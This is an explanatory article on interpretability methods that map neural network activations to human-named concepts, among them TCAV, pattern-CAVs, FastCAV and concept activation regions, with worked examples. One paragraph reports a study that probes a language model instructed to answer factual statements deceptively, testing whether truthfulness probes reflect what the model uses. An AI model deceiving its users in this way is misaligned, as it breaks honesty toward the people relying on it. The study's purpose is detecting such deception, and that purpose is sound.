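# Explaining neural network activations through concepts with learned non-linear maps

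## What does it mean to explain activations through concepts?

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list gives the output, such as the name of a bird species. The numbers along the way are the network's activations, and an activation vector is the list that one layer produces for one input. This list may hold a few dozen numbers or many thousands, depending on the layer.

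Anyone with access to the network can read its activations exactly, but the numbers are hard to interpret because nobody gave them a meaning. Training adjusts the network until its outputs come out right, and what the 417th number in the sixth layer responds to is a by-product of that. Concept-based explanation tries to translate activation vectors into properties that people already have words for. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), for example, break "zebra" down into "horselike" and "striped". Such an explanation would account for the output "zebra" by showing that the activations encode both properties and that the output depends on them.

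The better-known alternative is a heatmap that colours the pixels with the most influence on an output. A heatmap shows where in the picture the evidence is, but not whether the colour, texture or outline there made the difference. It also covers only one picture at a time. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, says the main advantage of concepts is that a link between a concept and a layer's activations holds for every input, so an inspector can learn something general about the network without looking through thousands of heatmaps.

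### Why not read the activations one at a time?

The simplest approach is to pair each unit of the network (each position in the activation vector) with one concept. Researchers tried this early on with a method called network dissection, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes. The method uses images in which people have outlined a concept, such as a bird's head, and marks the area of each image where a given unit is strongly active. If the outlined and marked areas overlap enough across the whole dataset, the unit counts as a detector for heads.

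Some units pass this test. But Lee and colleagues also report a follow-up in which a weighted combination of units matched a concept better than any single unit did. Many units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than a layer has units, so the features have to share units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that this is still a hypothesis, since polysemantic units can also arise when a layer has enough units for all its features. Whatever the cause, the evidence for one concept is spread over many activations, and one activation bears on many concepts, so a translation has to use the whole vector.

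### The concept map

Some notation makes the rest easier. Let $f$ be the explained network, that is, the trained network whose activations are in need of interpretation. Choose a layer and cut the network there. The first part, $f_1$, turns an input $x$ into the activation vector $h$ of that layer, and the second part, $f_2$, turns $h$ into the output:

$$h = f_1(x), \qquad f(x) = f_2(h).$$

The cut changes nothing about what the network computes, and it can go after any layer.

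A concept is a property of the input that people can name and label. It may have two values (striped or not), several (square, ellipse, heart), or a continuous range, as size does. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly for any reusable unit of information inside a network, including units for which no human word exists. Their usage may well be right for a theory of what networks represent, but it doesn't work for training a translator, because people can't label examples of a property they can't name.

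A concept map $g$ is a function, learned from examples, that takes the activation vector and returns the values of one or more concepts. For $k$ concepts,

$$g(h) = (g_1(h), \ldots, g_k(h)),$$

where $g_i(h)$ is the predicted value of concept $i$. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, who set the problem up in this way, argue for letting each $g_i$ return one of several values directly. Many methods instead split "shape" into separate yes-or-no concepts such as "is a square" and "is a circle", and then nothing prevents the map from answering yes to both for the same picture.

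To build the map $g$, someone chooses a concept and collects inputs labeled for it. They run the inputs through $f_1$, without changing its weights, and record each activation vector $h$. An ordinary learning algorithm then fits $g$ to predict the label from $h$. Finally, they test $g$ on pairs of vectors and labels that they kept out of the fitting. The accuracy on these pairs can be misleading when a concept is rare. If one bird in twenty has an orange bill, a map that always returns "no" is right 95% of the time without having learned anything about the concept.

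Language model researchers have long done the same thing and call it probing. A probe is any small model trained on frozen activations to predict a property, such as the length of a sentence or the part of speech of a word, so a concept map is a probe used for explanation.

### Straight and bent boundaries

So far, $g$ could be any function. The most important choice is whether it is linear or non-linear, and the difference is easiest to see in two dimensions.

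Suppose the layer had only two units. Every input then becomes a dot on a sheet of paper, with the first activation giving its distance to the right and the second its height. Colour the dots red for striped inputs and blue for the others. A linear classifier draws one straight line across the sheet and calls everything on one side striped. As a formula, it answers "striped" whenever

$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b > 0,$$

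where fitting the classifier means finding the numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. The arrow $(w_1, w_2)$ stands at right angles to the line and points to the striped side; this arrow is what the literature calls a concept activation vector. With a thousand units the line becomes a flat surface in a thousand-dimensional space, but the formula only gets longer.

Now suppose the red dots sit in two clumps, at the upper right and the lower left, and the blue dots sit in two clumps in the other corners. A straight line can put at most three of the four clumps on the correct side, so if the clumps are equally large, the best linear classifier is right 75% of the time. If the origin is in the middle of the sheet, the non-linear rule "$h_1 h_2 > 0$" sorts every dot correctly. The region it marks as striped has two separate pieces.

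Less contrived cases are easy to find. Suppose object size increases steadily in one direction across the sheet. Small objects are then at one end and large ones at the other, and a single line can separate either group from the rest. Medium-sized objects fill a band in between, which no single line can separate from both the small and the large objects.

A non-linear concept map can bend its boundary or break it into pieces. Two common types are kernel classifiers, which compare a new activation vector with labelled ones, and small neural networks with one or more layers between $h$ and the answer. A boundary that is flexible enough will also bend around individual dots that are in odd places by accident, so a good fit proves less. With a curved boundary, the direction toward "more striped" also depends on where the dot is, instead of being the same everywhere on the sheet as it is with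 a straight boundary.

### Presence and use

If $g$ predicts "striped" accurately for new inputs, the activation vector contains information about stripes. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, because although $g$ and $f_2$ both take $h$ as input, fitting $g$ doesn't involve running $f_2$. For example, the activations of a network that sorts birds by species might encode the colour of the sky because earlier layers computed it on the way to something else, even though nothing in $f_2$ responds to it.

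Every method for explaining activations therefore has to answer two separate questions, whether the concept is present in the activations and whether the network uses it for its output. Accuracy on new inputs is evidence only about presence, and a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. It may mean that the concept is absent, but also that $g$ was too simple or had too few examples to learn from. Evidence of use has to come from $f_2$. The most direct kind is an intervention, which changes the part of $h$ that carries the concept and runs $f_2$ on the altered vector to see whether the output changes. Holmberg and colleagues describe the difference between presence and use with two phrases from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "What if I see?" and "What if I do?".

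In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a concept's presence in activations and the model's use of it, for one linear probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". The probe was for truthfulness and was applied to activations at layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, here of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely they line up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Twelve directions were in the top hundred of both rankings.

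Next, the researchers removed directions from the activations and let the model finish its calculation. Removing sixteen directions that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of the statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only directions narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers made the rankings on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Some gap is also expected from the design, since the shared directions were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them. Still, the order was the same in all five reruns, which is evidence against treating a probe's weights as a list of what the model relies on.

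### Explaining a finished network or building a new one

A concept map explains a network without changing it. The alternative is to train a network to use concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-specified concepts, then computes its output from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) makes one by resizing a layer to have exactly one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for differences between each unit's value and its concept label. A user can then overwrite a concept by hand and see how the output changes.

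On photographs of birds, Koh and colleagues also found that linear probes on a standard network got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. This is weaker evidence against explaining networks after training than it seems, because the bottleneck models used the concept labels to train all their layers, whereas the probes had only the information the standard network kept. A linear probe may also miss concepts that a non-linear one would detect. The bottleneck models were less accurate at the main task of identifying the birds. The best one misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

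A more basic reason to want concept maps is that they can help explain a network that is already in use. A bottleneck model explains only its own outputs, so a hospital that relies on a trained network would learn nothing about that network by training a bottleneck model.

### Who chooses the concepts?

As described so far, both approaches begin with a list of concepts that people wrote. An algorithm can also search the activations for structure, for instance by grouping similar activation vectors or using a sparse autoencoder, and people then work out what it found. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues for discovering concepts this way, because a list written in advance may omit what the task requires and a network that outperforms people may have concepts worth learning from. The paper cites work in which grandmasters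 studied concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

The weak point of concept discovery is naming the directions it finds. De Santis and colleagues have a language model that can process images propose a name for a discovered direction, based on ten images that strongly activate it and ten that don't. They treat the name as a hypothesis and collect fresh labels for it before they train anything on it. When people choose the concept instead, its meaning is fixed before anyone looks at the activations, so it is clear when a map gets the concept wrong. Nearly all the concept maps in the sections below start from chosen concepts, so their explanations leave out any property that nobody thought to label, however much the network depends on it.

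### Two datasets

Two collections of images come up again and again in this work, one artificial and one messy.

dSprites consists of 737,280 small black-and-white pictures, each showing a single white shape. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, generated them by computer from six known factors: colour (always white), shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), orientation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). Every combination occurs exactly once, so that no factor gives away anything about another, and the labels contain no errors. This makes it possible to know in advance what a good explanation should find. Kazhdan and colleagues trained one network to recognise the shape and a second to tell apart all combinations of shape and scale. Both reached 100% accuracy on new pictures, which they could not have done without the concepts that define the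 task.

There is no such certainty with Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Paid online workers labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; fifteen of the attributes are for belly colour. Most studies follow Koh and colleagues in keeping only 112 attributes and giving all images of a species the same labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that this lets a model get the attributes right just by recognising the species.

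The network that Kazhdan and colleagues explain on this dataset names the right species for 82.7% of new photographs. Nobody knows which attributes it relies on, or whether it relies on them at all. The 82.7% may also be slightly too high. The network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and the dataset's web page, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, warns that the two collections overlap, so the network may have already seen some of the photographs it was tested on.

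## How do linear methods represent a concept and measure its effect?

The best-known linear method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to answer questions such as how sensitive a network's "zebra" output is to stripes. TCAV uses a linear classifier to test whether the activations contain the concept, and the network's gradients to test whether the output responds to it.

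### TCAV step by step

The user first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't need to have been trained with a label for stripes. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

Both sets go through $f_1$, and a linear classifier learns to distinguish the activation vectors of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The CAV, $v$, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures is the evidence that the concept is present in the activations. In the networks Kim and colleagues examined, accuracy was high in every layer for colours, but for objects and people it rose in the later layers.

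To measure use, take a picture $x$ of a zebra with activation vector $h$, and let $f_{2,k}(h)$ be the score that the rest of the network gives to class $k$, here "zebra". Move $h$ a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along the CAV and see how fast the score changes:

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f_{2,k}(h + \varepsilon v) - f_{2,k}(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla f_{2,k}(h) \cdot v.$$

This is the directional derivative of the zebra score along $v$. The gradient $\nabla f_{2,k}(h)$ has one entry per unit, which gives the rate at which the zebra score rises with that unit's activation. The sensitivity $S_k(x)$ is the sum of these entries weighted by the entries of the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it is positive:

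$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of pictures } x \text{ in class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures in class } k}.$$

A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score of 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

For a worked example, take a layer with two units, the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ and four zebra pictures:

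| Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| (0, 2) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 | 1.6 |
| (−2, 1) | 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 | −0.4 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. But the average sensitivity is 0.4, because the 1.6 outweighs both negative values. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the sensitivities as well as their signs. Sizes are hard to compare between concepts, though, because scaling every CAV to length one removes information about how far a real change in the concept would move the activations.

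Researchers can also replace the random pictures with pictures of related concepts. Fitting "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" gives a relative CAV, which separates stripes from those two textures instead of from pictures in general. Many of the published results use relative CAVs, so a high score for stripes in those results is relative to dots and mesh.

### How far to trust the score

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in an experiment where the right answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written across the bottom. The word always matched the picture for one network and matched it less reliably for the others. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each had relied on the image. The TCAV scores closely matched this reliance, both for cabs, where all four networks relied mainly on the image,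 and for cucumbers, where the reliance varied. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps for these networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

TCAV does worse when two concepts always occur together. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a dataset in which all vertical bars are red and all horizontal bars are green. Colour gets a high TCAV score on this dataset even if the network has learned to recognise only orientation.

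A classifier fitted to any two sets of images returns a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. In one layer, a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class failed this test.

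Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same network and concept may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and they find roughly this pattern in images, text, tables and mixed data. However, the score may still vary between runs. If a picture's true sensitivity is zero, a tiny change in the CAV can switch whether the picture counts as 0 or 1 in the score, no matter how many examples were used to fit the CAV.

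*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, $\Phi(\alpha S_k(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A sensitivity near zero now counts as about half a vote. With $\alpha = 1$, the four pictures in the table contribute 0.73, 0.42, 0.95 and 0.34 votes, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.61. Schnoor and colleagues also argue against dividing the examples among many CAVs. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, they find that a single CAV fitted to all the examples can match the average score of the many-run method with no more variance.

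### Net2Vec

At about the same time as TCAV, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, arrived at concept directions by extending network dissection, the unit-by-unit method. They worked with convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the image and produces a map with one activation per position. Net2Vec learns one weight $w_k$ per filter for each concept. To outline the concept in an image, it computes

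$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

at every position. $A_k(x)$ is the activation of filter $k$ there, and $T_k$ is a threshold that the filter exceeds only 0.5% of the time. The bracket is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Positions where $M(x)$ exceeds one half count as part of the concept. A second version averages each filter's map over the image and predicts only whether the concept appears somewhere.

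Fong and Vedaldi tried this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with more than a thousand labelled concepts. In the last convolutional layer, the weighted combination matched or beat the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts at detection and 75.7% at outlining. A shortage of data seems to explain many of the exceptions, since 103 of the 133 concepts that the combination detected less well had at most 20 positive training examples. Detection accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, though about 15 were enough for scenes.

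Concepts can also be compared by the angle between their weight vectors. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" in the outlining version, but "muzzle" and "paw" in the detection version. A concept's direction within a layer therefore depends on whether the weights were for outlining or detection. Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", but the match was weak, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

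Net2Vec measures how a layer encodes a concept. It has no equivalent of TCAV's gradient step, so it does not measure whether the network's output depends on that concept.

### Taking a step of finite size

A derivative describes an infinitely small step. If the zebra score rises at first along the CAV and soon falls again, the sensitivity is positive although any noticeable increase in stripes would lower the score. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, therefore take a real step of length $t$ in their method RCAV and run the rest of the network again:

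$$s_k(x) = f_{2,k}(h + t v) - f_{2,k}(h),$$

where $f_{2,k}$ is now the probability of class $k$.

To check the result for single pictures, they used images in which they could change the concept directly. In one set, microscope images of lymph nodes, they raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue during training so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They later measured how each prediction changed when they altered the contrast slightly. Given two images, RCAV correctly identified the one whose prediction was more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, while TCAV's derivative did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV was right 64% of the time and TCAV's derivative 53%. TCAV was meant for whole classes, so a test on single pictures puts it at a disadvantage, but its class score is a count of these same single-picture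 sensitivities.

RCAV also replaces the t-test with a permutation test. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels of the concept pictures, fit a CAV to the shuffled labels, and repeat this many times. A concept counts as significant only if few of the CAVs from shuffled labels score as far from neutral as the real one. They tried both tests on concepts that should be irrelevant to the class, textures for the great white shark and colours for the apron. Every concept was significant under the t-test, and none was under the permutation test after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose the pairings by intuition, and nobody knows whether the network ignores colour in aprons, but it is hard to defend a test that finds every concept in both sets significant.

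The finite step accounts for non-linearity in $f_2$, the part of the network after the chosen layer. RCAV uses the same CAV as before, so any error in the CAV's direction also affects RCAV.

### Why a good detector can point the wrong way

An example with two units shows how such an error arises. Suppose stripes raise the first activation by 1 and don't change the second, while brightness raises both by the same amount, which varies from picture to picture. A classifier that used only the first activation would mistake bright pictures for striped ones. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness, so the classifier learns weights proportional to $(1, -1)$. That direction is good for detecting stripes, but adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along $(1, 0)$.

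Now suppose the zebra score depends only on the second activation, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. Stripes then have no effect on the score. But the sensitivity along $(1, -1)$ is negative for every picture, so TCAV returns a score of 0, which means a consistent negative influence.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals like the brightness distractors. Their remedy, the pattern-CAV, is the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it:

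$$v_{\text{pat}} = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

If the striped pictures are no brighter on average than the others, brightness averages out and leaves a pattern-CAV of $(1, 0)$. Otherwise, the pattern-CAV also contains some brightness.

To test which direction better matches the change a concept causes in activations, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differ only in the concept, for instance by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion. The pattern-CAV was closer to the actual change than the classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with and without the concept, and Pahde and colleagues still recommend them for detection.

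They also used the directions to repair networks that had learned the timestamp as a shortcut, by training them further with a penalty for sensitivity along the CAV. They measured how much of the evidence for a prediction came from the timestamp with a heatmap method. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-CAV, but only to 55% with the CAV from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for TCAV. Two other networks hardly changed with either direction, so a better direction doesn't guarantee a successful repair.

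### FastCAV

Fitting a classifier is slow in a large layer. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured an average of about 302 seconds per CAV with an SVM on one recent image model. At that rate, the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues recommend would take 42 hours for one concept in one layer. FastCAV instead subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the concept examples, which took about 6 seconds. Across the models compared, FastCAV was 46 times faster on average.

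With $n_+$ concept examples and $n_-$ random ones, a line of algebra gives

$$\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}),$$

so FastCAV has exactly the same direction as the pattern-CAV, although one was a remedy for distractors and the other for long computing times. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that it matches the standard linear discriminant if the activations are normally distributed and vary equally in all directions around their averages. The brightness example breaks the second condition.

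In practice, the two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the model (angles of 26 to 36 degrees). FastCAV was slightly more accurate at detection in all but one of the models for which both had results. Its CAVs also changed much less when the random pictures changed. In Inception-v3, CAVs from different random sets had an average similarity of 0.80 with FastCAV and 0.34 with the SVM. Part of this difference comes from FastCAV's formula, which uses the average of the concept pictures, and that average stays the same from run to run.

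### Concept Boundary Vectors

Averages ignore the shape of the border between two concepts. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, starts from the border instead. The algorithm looks for pairs of activation vectors, one from each concept, that are close neighbours across it. Each pair $(a_+, a_-)$ gives an arrow of length one,

$$n = \frac{a_+ - a_-}{\lVert a_+ - a_- \rVert},$$

and the concept boundary vector is the single direction fitted to be as similar as possible to all these arrows.

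Walker tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, so a vector leads from 8 to 0, for example. For almost all pairs of digits, the boundary vector raised the score of the target digit more than a CAV did. This is only modest evidence that it represents the concept better, since the gradient of the score has the strongest effect of any direction, whether or not it means anything to people. The sum of the vectors from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 also resembled the vector from 1 to 3 more often with boundary vectors than with CAVs. But plain differences of averages add up this way automatically, because the average for 2 cancels.

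The computation needed to search for pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. In a larger network, Walker also found fewer pairs in the later layers, which leaves less data for fitting the vector.

### One direction to read, another to write

If detecting a concept and adding it call for different directions, a method can learn both. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) give each concept an encoding direction $s$, along which the network writes it into the activations, and a decoding direction $w$, which reads it out again. With one concept and one distractor $d$, the activation vector is

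$$h = a\,s + b\,d,$$

where $a$ is the strength of the concept and $b$ that of the distractor. If $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$, then $w \cdot h = a$, and the reading is free of the distractor. In the brightness example, $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (1, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$ meet both conditions.

The method learns the pairs without concept labels. It groups the activation vectors of image patches so that each patch belongs to only a few groups, and the boundary of each group supplies a decoding direction. The encoding direction then comes from how the activations vary with the decoded strength:

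$$\hat s = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h, a)}{\operatorname{var}(a)}.$$

Doumanoglou and colleagues compute this only from patches that contain the concept. Otherwise, mutually exclusive concepts would distort the estimate, for example when a patch showing a car cannot also show a tree. A further training term uses the explained network: it shifts the activations to a point where all the concept detectors are uncertain, and favours directions for which the network's output is also uncertain there.

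On artificial data with three concepts and two distractors, the method found all three concepts and recovered their encoding directions almost perfectly. The data followed the equation that the method assumes, so the result shows that it works when its assumptions hold. In real image networks, the directions were often easier to interpret than those from two standard methods for splitting activations into components. As with other discovered concepts, a person has to name these concepts after they are found.

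### What the direction buys

Gupta and Narayanan attribute the popularity of CAVs to the simplicity of a vector. For a layer with 1,000 units, a linear concept map has 1,000 weights and one threshold to fit. A general quadratic boundary, the next more flexible kind, has about half a million parameters. The linear map's small number of parameters is largely why a few dozen pictures can be enough for a CAV, although Schmalwasser and colleagues advise using at least 60 per concept.

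A direction also gives an obvious way to intervene, by replacing $h$ with $h + t v$ and letting the network finish its calculation. A positive $t$ adds the concept and a negative one removes it, and the same $v$ is used for every input. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work on language models that uses such vectors to steer generated text and change traits like honesty or sentiment.

However, earlier studies reviewed by Wenkmann and Garreau found that the CAV for a concept can change with the layer, the concept's position in the image and the choice of example images, so a vector fitted in one setting may not work in another. Every linear method also fits one direction per concept for each purpose, although the examples of a concept need not lie on one side of a flat boundary. Fong and Vedaldi named linearity as the limitation of their approach and left non-linear maps to future work.

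## What if a concept fills a region instead of lying along a direction?

A network can separate all its classes with flat boundaries even when no flat boundary separates the examples of a concept from other examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses this point to argue against representing concepts by directions. Training teaches a network to tell its classes apart without using concept labels, so nothing pushes the examples of a concept to one side of a flat boundary.

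### The stripes argument

Their example is a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Such a network typically computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output, plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. The border between two classes, where their scores are equal, is therefore a flat surface. If the network classifies well, flat surfaces must separate its classes in that layer.

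Suppose the layer has only two units and every picture of the same animal has the same activation vector:

| Animal | Activation vector | Striped | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (0, 0) | yes | $1 - h_1 - h_2$ |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | yes | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ |
| Lion | (0, 1) | no | $h_2 - h_1$ |
| Cow | (1, 0) | no | $h_1 - h_2$ |

At each animal's point, its own score is 1 and the other three are 0 or lower, so the network classifies all four correctly. A single line can also separate any one animal from the other three, such as $h_1 + h_2 = 0.5$ for the tiger.

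But the striped animals are in two opposite corners and the plain animals are in the other two, like the red and blue clumps earlier, so no line separates them. The point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the tiger and the zebra and also halfway between the lion and the cow, so it would have to be on both sides of any separating line.

The trouble comes from "or", since "striped" here means "tiger or zebra". In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) studied whether each class's region of activation space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. With an output layer like the one above, each class's region in the last layer is always convex. They also found approximately convex class regions in earlier layers of networks for images, sound, text and other data. The overlap of two convex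 regions is always convex, so combining concepts with "and" causes no difficulty, but combining them with "or" gives the union of their regions, which can have a gap in the middle or fall into two pieces.

### When is there room for a flat boundary?

The example proves that separating classes doesn't guarantee separating concepts, but it doesn't show how often real networks arrange their classes this way. Research on a pattern called neural collapse gives a reason to expect a more regular arrangement in the last layer of many networks. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that, late in training, the average activation vectors of the classes approach the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

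In a simplex, a flat boundary can separate any group of corners from the rest. To see why, measure the class averages from their common centre and scale them to length one. With $C$ classes, any two averages then have the inner product $-1/(C-1)$. If $m$ of the classes have the concept, add up their averages to get a direction $w$. The inner product of $w$ with a class average $\mu_j$ is

$$w \cdot \mu_j = \frac{C-m}{C-1} \ \text{ with the concept}, \qquad w \cdot \mu_j = -\frac{m}{C-1} \ \text{ without it}.$$

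The first value is positive and the second negative, whichever classes have the concept. For the four animals, the values are 2/3 and −2/3.

However, a perfect simplex can have at most one more class than the layer has units, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out. Four animals therefore can't form one in two units, and ten digits can't form one in five units, the size of the last hidden layer in the digit network that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested. Their bird network has 2,048 units for 200 species, which is more than enough. The stripes argument is therefore most convincing for narrow layers. In a wide last layer, it works only if the classes haven't collapsed into tight clusters or the concept varies within a class.

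### From examples to a region

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a weaker requirement called concept smoothness, which they adapt from semi-supervised learning. A layer encodes a concept if its activation space splits into a region where the concept is mostly present, called the concept activation region (CAR), and another where it is mostly absent. Two points that are close together in a densely populated part of the space must also be in the same region. The CAR may have a curved border or several pieces, and a flat border is a special case.

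To find the region, they first need a measure of closeness. A kernel $\kappa(h, h')$ is a function that is large when two activation vectors are close and small when they are far apart. With $N$ positive examples $h^+_n$ and $N$ negative examples $h^-_n$, the concept density at a point $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^+_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^-_n).$$

It is positive where the positive examples are more concentrated and negative where the negative ones are.

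For the four animals, take the kernel $\kappa(h, h') = \exp(-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2)$. The tiger is at distance 0 from itself, at squared distance 2 from the zebra, and at squared distance 1 from both plain animals. Its density is

$$\rho(0,0) = \frac{1 + e^{-2}}{2} - \frac{e^{-1} + e^{-1}}{2} \approx 0.568 - 0.368 = 0.20.$$

By symmetry, the zebra also has a density of about +0.20, and the lion and the cow have about −0.20. The sign of the density therefore separates the striped animals from the others, which no single line can do. The density is zero along the lines $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, which cross in the middle, and the striped region is the lower-left and upper-right quarters.

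These quarters extend forever, so the sign of the density can mislead far from the examples. At (5, 5), the sign alone would put the point in the striped region. The density there is positive but smaller than $10^{-14}$, because no examples are nearby.

The width of the kernel matters too. If it is very narrow, the density is close to 0.5 at each striped example and almost zero a short distance away, so the region contains little besides the examples themselves. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw something similar on handwritten digits, where the Matérn kernel fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse on new ones than the Gaussian kernel (the exponential kernel above with an adjustable width).

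Computing the density means comparing $h$ with every example. To mark out the region, they instead fit a support vector classifier, the kernel version of the SVM, which puts $h$ in the region when

$$\sum_n a_n\, \kappa(h, h^+_n) - \sum_n b_n\, \kappa(h, h^-_n) + \beta > 0.$$

Fitting the classifier sets the weights $a_n, b_n \geq 0$ and the constant $\beta$. Many weights are usually zero, so the classifier depends only on the remaining examples, which are called support vectors. The four animals all get the same weight, and $\beta$ is zero, so the boundary is the same cross as before.

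A curved boundary has no single direction along which to take TCAV's derivative. As a replacement score for class $k$, Crabbé and van der Schaar count how many of its members fall in the region:

$$\text{TCAR}_k = \frac{\text{number of pictures in class } k \text{ whose activation vector is in the region}}{\text{number of pictures in class } k}.$$

In the example, stripes have a TCAR score of 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. A similar score compares two concepts by dividing the number of pictures in both concepts' regions by the number in at least one.

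### Rotating the activation space

The activation vectors of a network are partly arbitrary. If we rotated them all by 45 degrees and had the next layer undo the rotation, the network would compute the same outputs. An explanation that changed under this rotation would depend on something irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two vectors, and rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the density, the support vector classifier and everything computed from them therefore stay the same under these transformations.

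This property is desirable, but it doesn't favour regions over directions, because a linear SVM also classifies every picture as before when the space rotates. Its boundary rotates with the examples. The guarantee doesn't cover stretching. If the network stored the first activation at a tenth of its size and the next layer multiplied it by ten, the outputs would be unchanged, but the tiger's density would fall from 0.20 to 0.003 with the same kernel.

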